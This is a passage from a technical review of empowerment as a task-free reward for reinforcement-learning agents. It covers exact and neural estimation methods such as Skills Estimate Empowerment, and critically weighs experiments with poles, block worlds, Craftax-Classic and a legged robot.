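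Computing the empowerment of states in advance is feasible for a cart and a pole, but a robot in a changing environment would have to compute it while moving. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), a paper on faster approximations, describes Blahut-Arimoto with sampled outcomes as unsuitable for this. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute". Later researchers have therefore mostly trained neural networks to estimate it.

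### Is exact empowerment a form of lookahead?

Computing empowerment exactly is itself a form of lookahead. The four-room grid experiment used a horizon of five steps so that the agent would have enough "lookahead" to consider entering other rooms. A longer horizon would have taken too much computation, since a cell in the middle of a room offers nine actions. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that an agent that estimates its own empowerment learns where its actions lead and could use this knowledge for ordinary planning. In 2008 they wrote that most of their calculations needed a model in which they could return the agent to a situation and try different actions. For this reason, they consider empowerment significantly harder to compute than other task-free objectives.

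The agent with the cart looks eleven steps ahead, one more than its horizon, because it computes the ten-step empowerment of the state that follows each of its two possible pushes. On the open grid, an agent of this kind needs predictions for the same 221 cells as a planner with a depth of eleven. The planner can stop as soon as it finds the nearest reward, but the empowerment agent has to count every state it can reach. The comparison is worse for empowerment in a noisy world, because a planner that maximizes expected reward can still merge repeated states and work backwards from the end, while the original definition of empowerment requires comparing whole action sequences.

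Exact empowerment therefore saves no computation over planning to the same depth, but the agent no longer needs a goal or any information about where rewards are. It may also get by with a shorter horizon, if control over the next few steps is a good sign of success much later. The pole example is encouraging because the agent looked only ten pushes, or 0.6 seconds, ahead. By always choosing the push with the higher empowerment, it kept the pole upright without being rewarded for it. The agent has more control over an upright pole, which can still fall either way, than over one that has tilted so far that it will fall whatever the agent does.

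In the block world, Salge and colleagues placed their agent on a small piece of land, cut off from a larger one by a stream of lava. The agent usually picked up a block, carried it to the stream and built a bridge. It calculated empowerment over a horizon of 15 steps, but chose each action only by the empowerment of the next state. Carrying a block seems to have given it more options than standing without one, and placing the block over the lava gave it still more. This only works if every step increases empowerment. As Salge and colleagues point out, an agent can remain stuck when all its actions reduce its empowerment, even if a much better place is only a few steps away.

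Klyubin and colleagues also used a 100-cell maze to argue that a local measure can reflect the layout of a whole environment. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have short average distances to all other cells. But the agent could reach about 85 cells in ten steps from the best-placed cell, so the measure was hardly local, and the result does not show that ten steps would be enough to reflect the layout of a 10,000-cell maze.

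Empowerment could also reduce an agent's computation if it were calculated outside the agent. Klyubin and colleagues suggest using it as the selection criterion in simulated evolution, which would produce agents that behave as if they were maximizing empowerment without computing it. A designer could also calculate the empowerment of every state in advance and store the results. These values don't depend on a goal, so they remain valid when the goal changes, as long as the world works the same way. But for a world with as many states as Crafter, the table would be too large to store.

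### Horizon, sensors and reactions

A state's score depends on several choices that the formula leaves to the designer, most obviously the horizon. In an open room of ten by ten cells, one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits everywhere except along the walls. With a horizon of 18 steps, the agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell scores 6.64 bits. Only horizons between these two can lead the agent from one part of the interior towards another. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a predator, which loses empowerment in the short term by spending time and energy on a hunt and gains it in the long term by eating. A short horizon would include only the loss.

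Empowerment counts only the effects that the agent's sensors can register. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by adding a box to their open grid. Without the box, an agent with a horizon of five steps can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. A box that the agent can't move blocks some routes and lowers the empowerment of nearby cells to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can choose between different final positions for the box as well as for itself. But if the agent senses only its own position, empowerment with the movable box is 5.93 bits across the whole grid.

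Empowerment also counts useless effects. Klyubin and colleagues describe an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash and see it. Empowerment favours keeping both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they help the animal in any other way. A designer can avoid some of this by restricting which effects the measure counts, as Salge and colleagues did when they compared final states only by the agent's location. Their agent dug and built to reach more places, and had no reason to arrange blocks just to have more arrangements. But deciding which effects matter requires some of the judgement about the task that a universal measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

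Computed empowerment also depends on how well the agent's model fits the world. If an agent hasn't learned what its actions do in some area, its model may predict random outcomes there. Salge and colleagues note that the agent would then avoid the area as though it were uncontrollable, even though exploring it might lead to greater control in the long run. Empowerment needs a model but gives the agent little reason to improve it, so Salge and colleagues describe it as a complement to curiosity.

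The original definition assumes that the agent fixes all its actions in advance. This simplifies the calculation but can underestimate the agent's control when the world is noisy. Suppose the agent stands in cell 3, the middle of the five-cell corridor. A gust of wind blows it to cell 2 or cell 4 with equal probability, and then it moves one cell left or right. If it chooses its move before the gust, "left" takes it to cell 1 or 3, and "right" takes it to cell 3 or 5. Half the time it lands in cell 3, where its choice can't be inferred from its position, so its empowerment is half a bit. If it chooses after seeing where the wind has blown it, it can always return to cell 3 or always avoid it. It can then choose reliably between two results, so its empowerment is one bit.

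*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a definition that allows for such reactions and includes the agent's whole path as well as its final state. It never gives a lower value than the original. Klyubin and colleagues warned that reactions make the computation more intricate, but including the path makes it easier again if the agent can see the full state. The total then splits into one term for each step, so a program can work backwards from the last step and merge repeated states, as a planner does, and its work no longer grows exponentially with the horizon. However, under the new definition, two routes to the same cell count as two options. In ten steps on the open grid, each of the 9,765,625 sequences traces a different path, so the agent's empowerment is 23.2 bits instead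 of 7.79.

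## How do neural networks estimate empowerment cheaply?

Calculating empowerment exactly requires evaluating every action sequence and every outcome, separately for each state. A neural network can instead learn from a sample of sequences and generalize to the rest. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, did this by training a network to infer from an outcome which actions had led to it. If the network is usually right, the actions must have made a recognizable difference to the outcome, which is what empowerment measures.

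### Guessing the actions from the outcome

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so one can also write the quantity that Klyubin and colleagues maximize as

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

H(A | s) is the uncertainty about the action sequence before anyone sees the outcome. It is easy to calculate, because the agent sets its own action probabilities. H(A | S′, s) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. It depends on the true probability of each sequence given the outcome, which the agent doesn't know, so Mohamed and Rezende use the network's guess, q(a | s′, s), in its place. Score each guess by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual sequence. No guess can beat the true probabilities on average, and therefore

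I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | S′, s)],

where E is the average over the sequences tried and their outcomes. This is called a variational lower bound, and Mohamed and Rezende take it from earlier work by Barber and Agakov. It equals the mutual information if the network gives the true probabilities.

The agent at the gap fails half its jumps. Its empowerment is 0.322 bits, which it reaches by jumping with probability 0.4. Before the outcome is known, there are 0.971 bits of uncertainty about whether it jumped. If the agent is now across the gap, it must have jumped. If it is still on the near side, the probability that it jumped is 0.25. A network that gives these probabilities recovers the full 0.322 bits. A network that gives 0.5 to each action whenever the agent is on the near side recovers only 0.171 bits. This second estimate is lower because its action probabilities are less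 accurate, even though the agent has just as much control.

The bound saves computation because the agent can estimate the average from experience, without knowing how likely each outcome was. It tries a sequence, records the start, the actions and the end, and trains the guessing network on these records. A second network proposes the sequences to try and learns to favour those that the guessing network can identify from their outcomes, much as Blahut-Arimoto shifts probability towards sequences with distinctive outcomes. The second network also learns to estimate empowerment directly from the state, so after training the agent can estimate a state's empowerment with one pass through the network.

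Mohamed and Rezende tested the estimates in rooms and mazes with at most 400 states, where Blahut-Arimoto could compute the exact values. The networks took a 20 by 20 pixel image of each room as input and used a horizon of five steps. In an environment with two rooms, the correlation between the estimates and the exact values rounded to 1.00, and the maps of high and low empowerment also matched in the other layouts. The computation for the guessing network grows linearly with the horizon, rather than exponentially as it does for Blahut-Arimoto.

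The method was fragile outside small environments. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) found that it worked for a ball in a box, where the centre should score highest, but failed to give a high score to an upright pendulum. They attribute this to the variational approach in general, which needs a lot of data and is often unstable, partly because several networks have to learn from each other's outputs before those outputs are accurate. Ji and colleagues had similar trouble with a simulated four-legged robot. Errors in the guessing network distorted the choice of sequences, which in turn gave that network worse data. The empowerment estimates were very large at the start of training, and the robot barely moved. Mohamed and Rezende never released their code, so this was a reimplementation, and the original might have done somewhat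 better.

### Assuming a simple kind of channel

Zhao and colleagues avoided the guessing network by assuming a particular relation between actions and outcomes:

outcome = G(s) × actions + noise.

Here G(s) is a table of how strongly each action affects each part of the outcome from state s, and the noise follows a bell curve. Information theory has a formula for the capacity of such a channel, given a limit on how strong the actions can be. With a single action and a single outcome, the capacity is 1 bit if the action can produce three times as much variance in the outcome as the noise does, and 2 bits if it can produce 15 times as much. With many actions, the formula assigns most of the available strength to the combinations that affect the outcome most.

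The agent then only has to learn G(s), which it can do by training a network to predict outcomes from recorded actions. Few environments fit the formula directly, so Zhao and colleagues trained further networks to convert states and action sequences into lists of numbers that fit it better. Their method gave the upright pendulum a high empowerment score even when the agent saw only images, and the trained agent swung the pendulum up and balanced it.

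In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) explain why this approach suits a pendulum. If the controls are weak, one can calculate the equivalent of G(s) from the known equations of motion. Empowerment then depends on how sensitive future states are to small pushes, and an upright pendulum is very sensitive to them.

This method also had trouble with larger tasks. Ji and colleagues point out that it needs records of many different action sequences from the states with high empowerment, and these records become harder to collect as the number of moving parts grows. In their tests, the four-legged robot stayed where it was. When they measured empowerment by the position of a ball, the robot sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where the robot can do less with it. Here too, they had to fill in parts of the method because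 the published code was incomplete.

Both methods also keep the original assumption that the agent fixes its actions in advance. Their empowerment estimates for a legged robot therefore exclude places it can reach only by reacting when it stumbles.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Skill learning replaces the fixed action sequence with a code. A policy receives the code along with the current state, so it can react to events and still behave differently for each code. The behaviour that goes with one code is a skill. A classifier then looks at where the agent started and where it is later, and estimates which code the policy received. The policy's reward is

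r = log₂ [q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z)],

where z is the code, s₀ the starting state, s₊ the later state, p(z) the probability of drawing that code and q the probability that the classifier gives it.

Suppose there are four equally likely codes. At first they all produce similar behaviour, so the classifier gives each code a probability of 0.25, and the reward is zero. But if the agent drifts north slightly more often under the first code, the classifier learns to associate north with that code. The policy then earns more reward by going north under the first code and somewhere else under the other three. Once the classifier gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, the reward is 1.85 bits. If the codes lead to four clearly different places, the reward can approach 2 bits, the most that four codes can convey.

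*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) describes this as the objective behind most skill-learning methods. The objective is Mohamed and Rezende's bound with a code in place of the action sequence. The average reward is at most the mutual information between the code and the later state. This mutual information is the skills' effective empowerment, the control they actually exert from the starting state.

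This objective also handles the noisy television better than prediction error does. The static doesn't depend on which code the policy receives, so it doesn't help the classifier identify the code. Bastankhah and colleagues added random numbers to the observations in a maze, a four-legged robot task and a simulated kitchen. The features that the classifier's network extracted varied with the real state roughly a thousand or more times as much as they varied with the random numbers.

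Skill learning usually starts every skill from the same state or close to it, which limits what the objective can achieve. Consider an agent in the corner of the large open grid, with skills that last two steps. It can reach six cells, so the best possible set of skills has an effective empowerment of 2.58 bits. From the middle of the grid it could have 3.70 bits, but the agent gets no reward for moving there first, because the objective only improves what it does from its starting state. Longer skills may pass through the middle, but only on the way to other cells.

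*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker on a mountain to explain two kinds of empowerment. Effective empowerment is like walking down one of many trails, which exercises control, while seeking potential empowerment is like climbing to the peak and staying there, which keeps all the trails available. The potential empowerment of a state is the effective empowerment of the best possible skills from that state. An agent can therefore use its skills to measure how good a state is, if it practises them in more than one state.

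### Skills Estimate Empowerment

Ji and colleagues based their method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), on this relation. SEE trains a skill policy to follow codes and a potential policy to find places where the codes lead to many distinguishable results.

In each training episode, the potential policy acts for the first 100 steps and so chooses the state from which the agent practises a skill. The program then draws a random code, and the skill policy follows it for the remaining 300 steps in the robot tasks, or up to 900 in Craftax-Classic.

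The classifier trains on pairs of states from these skills. Contrastive successor features, an earlier skill-learning method, used states one step apart. SEE chooses the number of steps between them at random, with an average of 100 in the robot tasks and 20 in Craftax-Classic. Short gaps are the most common, just as a discount factor gives more weight to the near future, but long gaps occur often enough for slow effects to count toward the estimate.

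The training is contrastive, which means that the classifier has to pick the code that the policy actually followed from a batch that also contains wrong ones. For the four-legged robot, a batch holds 1,024 codes. Each code is a direction, and a network φ turns each state into a point. The score for a code is

f = z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)] / 0.1.

The score is high if the point has moved in the direction of the code. To get the reward in the formula above, the program subtracts the logarithm of the average of eᶠ over many random codes from this score.

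The skill policy learns to maximize this reward, and in doing so it learns a value function, which predicts the discounted average reward from a given state under a given code. Averaging these values over all codes gives

average of V(s₀, z) ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment.

The first gap exists because the classifier is imperfect, and the second because better skills might exist. In practice, SEE averages over eight random codes and gives the potential policy that average as its reward for being in the state. The reward is high if a randomly chosen code would probably lead from that state to a recognizable result.

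Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between a perfect classifier and an improved skill policy can only increase the mutual information, but they also say that these conditions fail with neural networks. The first inequality has a similar weakness, since it holds for the true average reward, which a network can overestimate. SEE's output is best understood as an estimate that should be too low if all the parts work well.

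### Which parts matter

Ji and colleagues tested whether the two-stage episodes were necessary by training the two policies in separate episodes that began from the same starting states. The skills still worked from those states, but the potential policy no longer reliably found the centre of the robot's arena or the blocks in a building task. This makes sense, because the value function had to estimate how well skills would work in places where the agent had never practised them.

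Subtracting the average score also affected results in Craftax-Classic. The reward needs the subtraction to measure information, but the subtraction discourages exploration. SEE therefore leaves it out for the first 30 per cent of training, phases it in over the next 50 per cent and applies it fully for the rest. Agents trained this way unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements in an episode. Agents trained with the full subtraction from the start unlocked far fewer, and agents trained without it unlocked more than 9. Without the subtraction, the reward no longer estimates a lower bound on empowerment, so the achievements can't all be credited to maximizing empowerment.

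No version of the classifier worked best everywhere. Empowerment is defined relative to a particular starting state, but a classifier trained only on the states where skills began tended to memorize them. SEE has two ways around this:

- In the robot tasks, it also trains on pairs that begin in the middle of a skill. This gives the classifier more variety but departs from the strict definition of empowerment.
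- In Craftax-Classic, it copies the state of the game at the point where a skill begins and runs new skills from the copy. This keeps the strict definition but requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

When Ji and colleagues used the second approach for the four-legged robot and counted every part of its state, the potential policy hardly moved the robot. When they used the first approach in Craftax-Classic, the empowerment estimates collapsed, even though the agents still unlocked many achievements. Each variant had only three training runs, compared with five for the main method.

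### Differences too small to matter

The hardest problem for these methods is that a classifier can tell skills apart by useless differences. Ji and colleagues track the four-legged robot on an arena of 576 square metres. A set of skills that reliably brought it to any chosen square metre would convey 9.2 bits. If the robot instead stood still and bent one knee to one of 1,024 angles, spaced a thousandth of a degree apart, the whole range would be about one degree. In a precise simulator, a classifier could still learn to tell these angles apart, and the skills would convey 10 bits. Measured by information alone, they would give the robot more control than the skills that take it anywhere in the arena.

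In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that when states are continuous, for any number of skills and any distance, however small, there is an environment in which that many distinguishable skills all stay within that distance of each other. As the number grows and the distance shrinks, empowerment increases without limit while the skills become useless for any task whose reward changes smoothly from place to place. On a grid, two different positions are at least one cell apart, which is partly why the exact calculations of the 2000s didn't run into this problem.

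Bastankhah and colleagues' result on noise doesn't prevent this problem. Random static doesn't count towards empowerment because the agent can't control it, but the robot can control its knee.

SEE's main defence is random noise, which Ji and colleagues add to both states when training the classifier. For the four-legged robot, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the joint angles are in radians, as they usually are in such simulators, that is almost three degrees, which would mask the differences between all 1,024 positions of the knee. The robot can then earn a reward only by making larger changes. The policies still receive the exact state, so the noise doesn't make the robot clumsier.

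The classifier's scoring rule is a second defence. The score depends on movement in one direction through the space of φ, so a skill does best if it keeps going that way. Ji and colleagues also tried a more flexible classifier that could use any relation between the two states. With the robot on its own, the flexible classifier raised the estimated empowerment but made the behaviour worse. When a ball was added, the skills barely moved it, and it visited 280 of the 576 squares during training, compared with 539 under SEE.

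Designers can also choose which parts of the state count towards empowerment, as Salge and colleagues did in the block world. In the version with a ball, the classifier received only the ball's position, so twitching a knee without moving the ball earned no reward. In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues counted only the inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with full control over its health would also have a skill for damaging it.

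All of these defences depend on what the designer counts as control. A high empowerment estimate is also weak evidence that an agent controls anything important. Ji and colleagues therefore judged their agents by separate measures, such as how close the robot came to the ball.

### What the networks save

Klyubin and colleagues needed 640,000 simulated runs to measure the empowerment of a cart and pole in a single state. A trained SEE network needs only a few passes for each of eight codes. After training, the potential policy can act without even these passes, because it has learned which actions lead to empowered states. It chooses each action from observations and memory, without predicting the consequences. Mohamed and Rezende's agents still used a little lookahead, since they compared the empowerment expected after each possible next action.

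SEE moves computation from search at decision time into training. Each run in Craftax-Classic took 2 billion steps of play, 40 times as many as Hafner's agent took to train on the task reward in Crafter. The copied games added 0.9 steps for every step of play, which Ji and colleagues did not count towards the 2 billion, so the total was about 3.8 billion. That is about a five-hundredth of the number of branches in a plain ten-step search for one decision. A planner that skips useless actions has only 280 million branches to search per decision, so the same total would cover about 13 decisions, or more if the planner also merges repeated states. These figures exclude the computation used to update the networks, and the learned policy might not choose the same actions as a search would.

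Training a policy saves computation only if the policy is used many times under the same rules. Ji and colleagues evaluated their agents in 128 newly generated worlds without retraining the policy for each one. But if the rules of the game changed, the skills, the value function and the potential policy could all be wrong, and the agent would have no search to fall back on.

Like a policy trained on empowerment, a policy trained on a task reward can act without search, because its training has already taken long-run consequences into account. Empowerment adds a reward that is available before anyone has chosen a task, and SEE estimates it with little enough computation to make training practical in a game as large as Craftax-Classic.

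The estimate takes little compute partly because it covers only what the agent has learned to do. A pickaxe adds little to the estimate for an agent that has never learned to mine, even if a better agent could use it to reach much of the game. Under SEE, such an agent has little reason to pick up the pickaxe until it begins using one in some of its skills, perhaps by accident.

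## Do agents trained to maximize empowerment gain control of their environment?

Agents that maximize empowerment have balanced poles, built staircases and gathered materials for tools without being rewarded for it. The early experiments used small worlds, and most gave the agents a perfect model of their surroundings. In 2026, Ji and colleagues got similar behaviour from agents that learned by playing a much larger game. But the designers usually chose which parts of the world the agent should control, and this choice explains much of what the agents did.

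### Early experiments in small worlds

Klyubin and colleagues gave the cart-and-pole agent a perfect simulator and counted only the pole's angle towards its empowerment. By this measure, a pole that leans but is already swinging back up can score 0.07 bits more than an upright one. The agent can't reach and stay in such states with its own pushes, so it ends up balancing the pole.

Balancing a pole is a standard task in control engineering, but Klyubin and colleagues concede that it's easy to invent tasks that empowerment doesn't serve, such as making the pole fall to the right. They argue that an upright pole is still a good starting point, because the agent can let it fall to the right at any time but can't lift it once it has fallen.

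In a second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to choose an agent's sensors instead of its actions. The agent was on a grid with a signal source in the middle, and simulated evolution selected the sensors that gave it the highest four-step empowerment. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact clusters of detectors that registered roughly where the agent was relative to the source. From 12 cells on, the best sensors were arcs that registered only the source's direction. In a third experiment, a Sony AIBO robot dog tilted its head at random while the researchers repeatedly placed a book in front of it and removed it. They searched for a two-state memory that would increase the robot's empowerment, and the best ones tended to track whether the book was there. These two experiments suggest that empowerment can help to design a body or a memory, but neither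 agent acted to gain control.

The agents in Salge and colleagues' block world changed their surroundings as well as their own position. Three kinds of agent each started alone on top of five layers of earth, in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high. They all maximized empowerment by the same procedure but had different bodies. The standard agent could climb one block at a time, and over 1,000 turns it usually dug down and stacked the blocks into staircases. A flying agent dug out the blocks and destroyed them, because they were only obstacles to it. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, because it could not have got back out of a hole.

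Salge and colleagues then estimated how much empowerment these worlds would offer to an agent with a different body. Each world suited the kind of agent that had shaped it, climber or flyer, better than it suited the other kind. This is good evidence of control over the environment, because the staircases stay in place and a second climber could use them immediately. The agent that stayed on the surface shows a weakness of the measure. It could walk to only nine places without digging, but its estimated empowerment also included underground places that it could visit only by leaving the surface permanently.

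A further experiment added lava, which started in one corner of a small world and spread every five turns. An agent died if it came next to the lava. At first the lava hardly affected what the agents did, because it cut off few places. Once it began to confine them, most put down a block, stepped onto it and stayed there. Others dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials, but some ended up on an island one block wide, where they could do almost nothing.

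All these agents had an exact model of how their environment would respond to each action. Salge and colleagues mention that Jung, Polani and Stone had already controlled pendulums in 2011 with an empowerment agent that learned the dynamics from data. Mohamed and Rezende estimated empowerment from images, though only over five steps. In a maze filling with lava, their agent walled off a corridor and stayed safe inside. In two rooms separated by a locked door, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards.

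Mohamed and Rezende also tested an agent that rolled around a simulated 3D arena as a ball while a second ball chased it, and it learned to escape. Being caught moved the agent to a random place instead of killing it. This probably still lowered its empowerment, because its earlier actions no longer determined where it was. They present these results as maps of estimated empowerment and traces of the agent's path, which show that such behaviour can occur but not how reliably it does.

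### Achievements in Craftax-Classic

Craftax-Classic is a harder test because the agents start without a model and see only part of the map. Ji and colleagues trained five agents from different random starting points and tested each in 128 new worlds. Each agent followed its potential policy for the first 100 steps of an episode and its skill policy for the rest. The agents consistently unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode.

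In one example, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Starting from the same point, different skills then led the agent to sleep, make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. Collecting wood makes sense for an agent that maximizes empowerment over its inventory, because it can keep the wood or turn it into a pickaxe or a sword, which gives it more possible inventories.

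The best earlier method based on an intrinsic reward unlocked about 5.5 achievements. Ji and colleagues take this figure from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), by Faisal Mohamed, Ji and others, and say the amount of training was the same. The comparison is less even than that suggests, because they say their own result took a billion steps of play while their list of settings gives two billion, and neither number includes the copied games. They also didn't rerun the earlier method with their own choice of variables.

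The number of steps also affects what the agents were maximizing, because SEE gradually phases in the subtraction that turns the skill reward into an estimate of empowerment. If the agents reached 7 or 8 achievements after a billion steps, only 40 per cent of that subtraction was in effect at that point.

The achievements also overlap with the reward. Ji and colleagues measured empowerment using 12 inventory items, which in this game are six materials and six tools. Of the 22 achievements, 12 are for collecting each material and making each tool. Another four are for placing a table, a furnace, a plant or a stone, which all use up materials. An agent that learns to change its inventory in many ways will therefore unlock achievements almost automatically. The other six are for eating a cow, eating a plant, drinking, waking up, and defeating a zombie or a skeleton.

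Despite this overlap, the result is nontrivial, because the agents had to discover how to make a pickaxe and mine stone, which random play in Crafter almost never does. But the game counts an achievement the first time it happens in an episode, whether or not the agent could do it again. An agent could therefore unlock many achievements by wandering around and collecting whatever it found, without having the reliable control that empowerment measures.

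Ji and colleagues show that estimated empowerment and the number of achievements both rose during training. However, the two did not track each other in the variants of SEE without the subtraction or with the other classifier, so the number of achievements is a poor measure of how well an agent maximizes empowerment. The achievements do show that the agents learned to do a fair amount in the game without being rewarded for any of them.

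The agents were still far from mastering their environment. The achievements in the example stop at stone and a furnace, well short of iron tools and diamonds. The short horizon may be one reason. The classifier's horizon is 20 steps on average, and the policies use a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. Gathering everything needed for an iron pickaxe usually takes much longer than 20 steps, although the agent can still do it if each stage increases its empowerment.

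### Staying alive

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, extend the argument that an agent will avoid death to preserve its empowerment. They expect it to also avoid paths that gradually reduce its options.

Ji and colleagues' agents learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, although health did not count towards their empowerment. A simpler explanation than a drive for control may be that staying alive earned them more reward. The potential policy receives its estimated empowerment as a reward at every step, so if the estimates are usually positive, an agent that dies loses all later rewards. Any reward that is positive at every step gives an agent the same reason to stay alive.

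A reward for survival alone would do the same, which raises the question of whether empowerment adds anything. Salge and colleagues considered this for their lava experiment and assumed that a large penalty for touching lava would also teach an agent to avoid it. But that agent would learn only to avoid lava, while theirs also dug tunnels to have more room to move.

Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison in Craftax-Classic. They rewarded an agent with 1 point for every step it stayed alive. They report that it learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. They give no figures, so it is unclear how large the difference was or whether the survival agent lived longer.

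The comparison suggests that the crafting did not come from the value of staying alive. It does not show that the crafting came from empowerment, because the survival reward also had nothing to do with the inventory, while empowerment depended entirely on it. A more informative comparison would reward an agent just for changing its inventory, or for owning many kinds of item. If that agent made tools just as well, the choice of variables could explain the crafting without empowerment. If it collected wood and never made anything, the case for empowerment would be much stronger.

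Shelter-building is the most striking behaviour in the paper, but the evidence for it is weak. In the main example, the agent has surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues interpret as building a house for defence against enemies. This example comes from a single training run, and they show one selected scene of placed objects from each of the other four runs.

Placing a plant uses up a sapling, and placing a table uses up wood. Both actions change the inventory, so the agent has a reason to place plants and tables even when no enemy is near. To conclude that it builds for protection, we would need evidence that it builds more often when enemies are around and that it then lives longer. Ji and colleagues also say that this behaviour appears early in training. If that means the first 30 per cent, the agent learned it before the skill reward became an estimate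 of empowerment.

### A robot, a ball and three blocks

Ji and colleagues' robot experiments have clearer measures of success. They placed a four-legged robot in a walled arena with a ball, let the potential policy act for 100 steps, and measured where the robot was. In the first task, empowerment covered all 42 numbers that describe the robot and the ball. The robot walked from its starting corner to the middle of the arena and stayed there, and its skills then took it in different directions. In the second task, empowerment covered only the ball's position. The robot walked to the ball, and its skills kicked and dribbled it in different directions.

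A third task used a robotic gripper and three blocks in the corner of a play area. Only the positions of the blocks counted. The gripper started far away, moved behind the blocks and stayed there until the skills took over and knocked the blocks in different directions. This is a modest form of control, but the potential policy had clearly found where the gripper could move the blocks.

The starting positions make the first two results harder to interpret. In the second task, the robot started four-fifths of the way from its usual corner to the ball, so it had little searching to do. In the first task, the ball lay 1.5 metres beyond the centre of the arena, and the ball's position was among the 42 numbers. Ji and colleagues say the robot walked to the centre because it can do more away from the walls. This fits what earlier researchers found in empty rooms, but the robot may have gone there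 partly to be near the ball.

The two older methods, Mohamed and Rezende's and Zhao and colleagues', did worse in all three tasks. With either method, the gripper disturbed the blocks but did not stay near them. Ji and colleagues had first tested their own versions of both methods on a pendulum and on a ball in a box, and the results matched Zhao and colleagues' reported results, which makes a serious programming error less likely.

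Other differences could have affected the comparison. Ji and colleagues trained the older methods with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from SEE's, and they measured empowerment over fixed sequences of 30 actions for one method and 100 for the other. They did not run either method in Craftax-Classic, so their result there is not compared with another way of maximizing empowerment.

### The designer's choice of variables

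In each of these experiments, what the agents did closely follows what the designers chose to count:

| Environment | What counts towards empowerment | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | The pole's angle | Balanced the pole |
| Block world | The agent's location | Built staircases and bridges, dug caves |
| Arena, first task | All 42 numbers for the robot and the ball | Walked to the centre |
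| Arena, second task | The ball's position | Walked to the ball and kicked it |
| Gripper | The positions of three blocks | Moved to the blocks and knocked them around |
| Craftax-Classic | 12 inventory items | Gathered materials and made tools |

The two arena tasks are the most informative because they used the same robot, arena and training method. When Ji and colleagues reduced the 42 numbers to two, the ball's position, the robot went to the ball instead of the centre and kicked it around. The robot's starting point also changed, but that can hardly explain the kicking. Choosing the ball's position as the thing to control comes close to giving the robot a task.

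Choosing what an agent should control differs from giving it a task. A task reward for playing with the ball would have to specify where the ball should go, while empowerment rewards the ability to send it to many different places. The agent also has to find out how to gain control. For example, nobody told the agents in Craftax-Classic that a table would help them, or told the climber in the block world to build stairs.

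One can also argue that every agent needs some such restriction. Salge and colleagues point out that animals sense only part of the world and that their senses evolved along with their bodies. In earlier simulations that penalized agents for each sensor, the agents evolved to keep sensors that added enough empowerment to outweigh the penalty and to lose others. On this view, a designer restricts what an artificial agent senses, as evolution has already done for animals.

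The analogy with evolution is limited because evolution tested its choices over many generations, while Ji and colleagues chose the inventory partly because they already knew what kind of control they wanted. Leaving out health, hunger and thirst was sensible, but it relied on knowing that an agent should want high health and has no use for low health, and that knowledge doesn't come from empowerment.

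Mohamed and Rezende instead let their agents count everything visible in an image towards empowerment. They saw this as an advantage because nobody had to decide in advance whether boxes or keys mattered. It worked in small images with few objects, where most of what the agent could change was also useful. In a richer world, the agent could change many more things that don't matter. In Ji and colleagues' first arena task, counting everything still led to sensible behaviour, but only with SEE's defences against tiny, useless movements.

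A narrow choice of variables also limits what we can conclude from the results about control in general. The agents in Craftax-Classic had no direct reason to change the map, since only the inventory counted towards their empowerment. A wall around the agent could increase its empowerment only indirectly, for example by keeping it alive to collect more things. Salge and colleagues suggested that counting the blocks around their agent, as well as its location, could lead it to build a greater variety of structures.

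### Gaining and spending power

Ji and colleagues write that their agents first gain power and then use it. The potential policy gains empowerment by walking to the centre, approaching the ball or collecting materials, and the skills use it up. They illustrate this with plots of estimated empowerment, which rises while the potential policy acts. Each plot covers one training run and four skills.

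These experiments measure power as the number of bits a random code can convey about later inventories or positions. The same networks produce this estimate and the potential policy's reward, so a rising estimate shows that the policy is getting more reward, but whether it has also gained control depends on how accurate the networks are. The distances to the centre, the ball and the blocks are measured without the networks, and they confirm that the robot and the gripper moved to places from which they could plausibly do more.

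The idea that acting uses up options fits some of these cases better than others. An agent that turns its wood into a table no longer has the wood, but a robot that leaves the centre of the arena can walk back, and one that has kicked the ball away can follow it. In the block world, the agent that couldn't climb would have permanently lost its options by digging, and it mostly stayed where it was. An agent that only maximizes potential empowerment has no reason to use its options unless doing so leads to more of them. In SEE, the agent uses them after 100 steps because the program switches to the other policy.

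One could test gained control more directly by running the same set of skills from the starting state and from the state the potential policy reaches, then comparing how many different outcomes they reliably produce. For example, in Craftax-Classic, one could check whether the same code leads to a pickaxe in most new worlds, and whether it does so more often after the first 100 steps. Ji and colleagues have published their source code, so other groups could run this test, but they have had little time to do so since the paper appeared in October 2026.

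## Do agents rewarded for novelty or coverage gain control as well?

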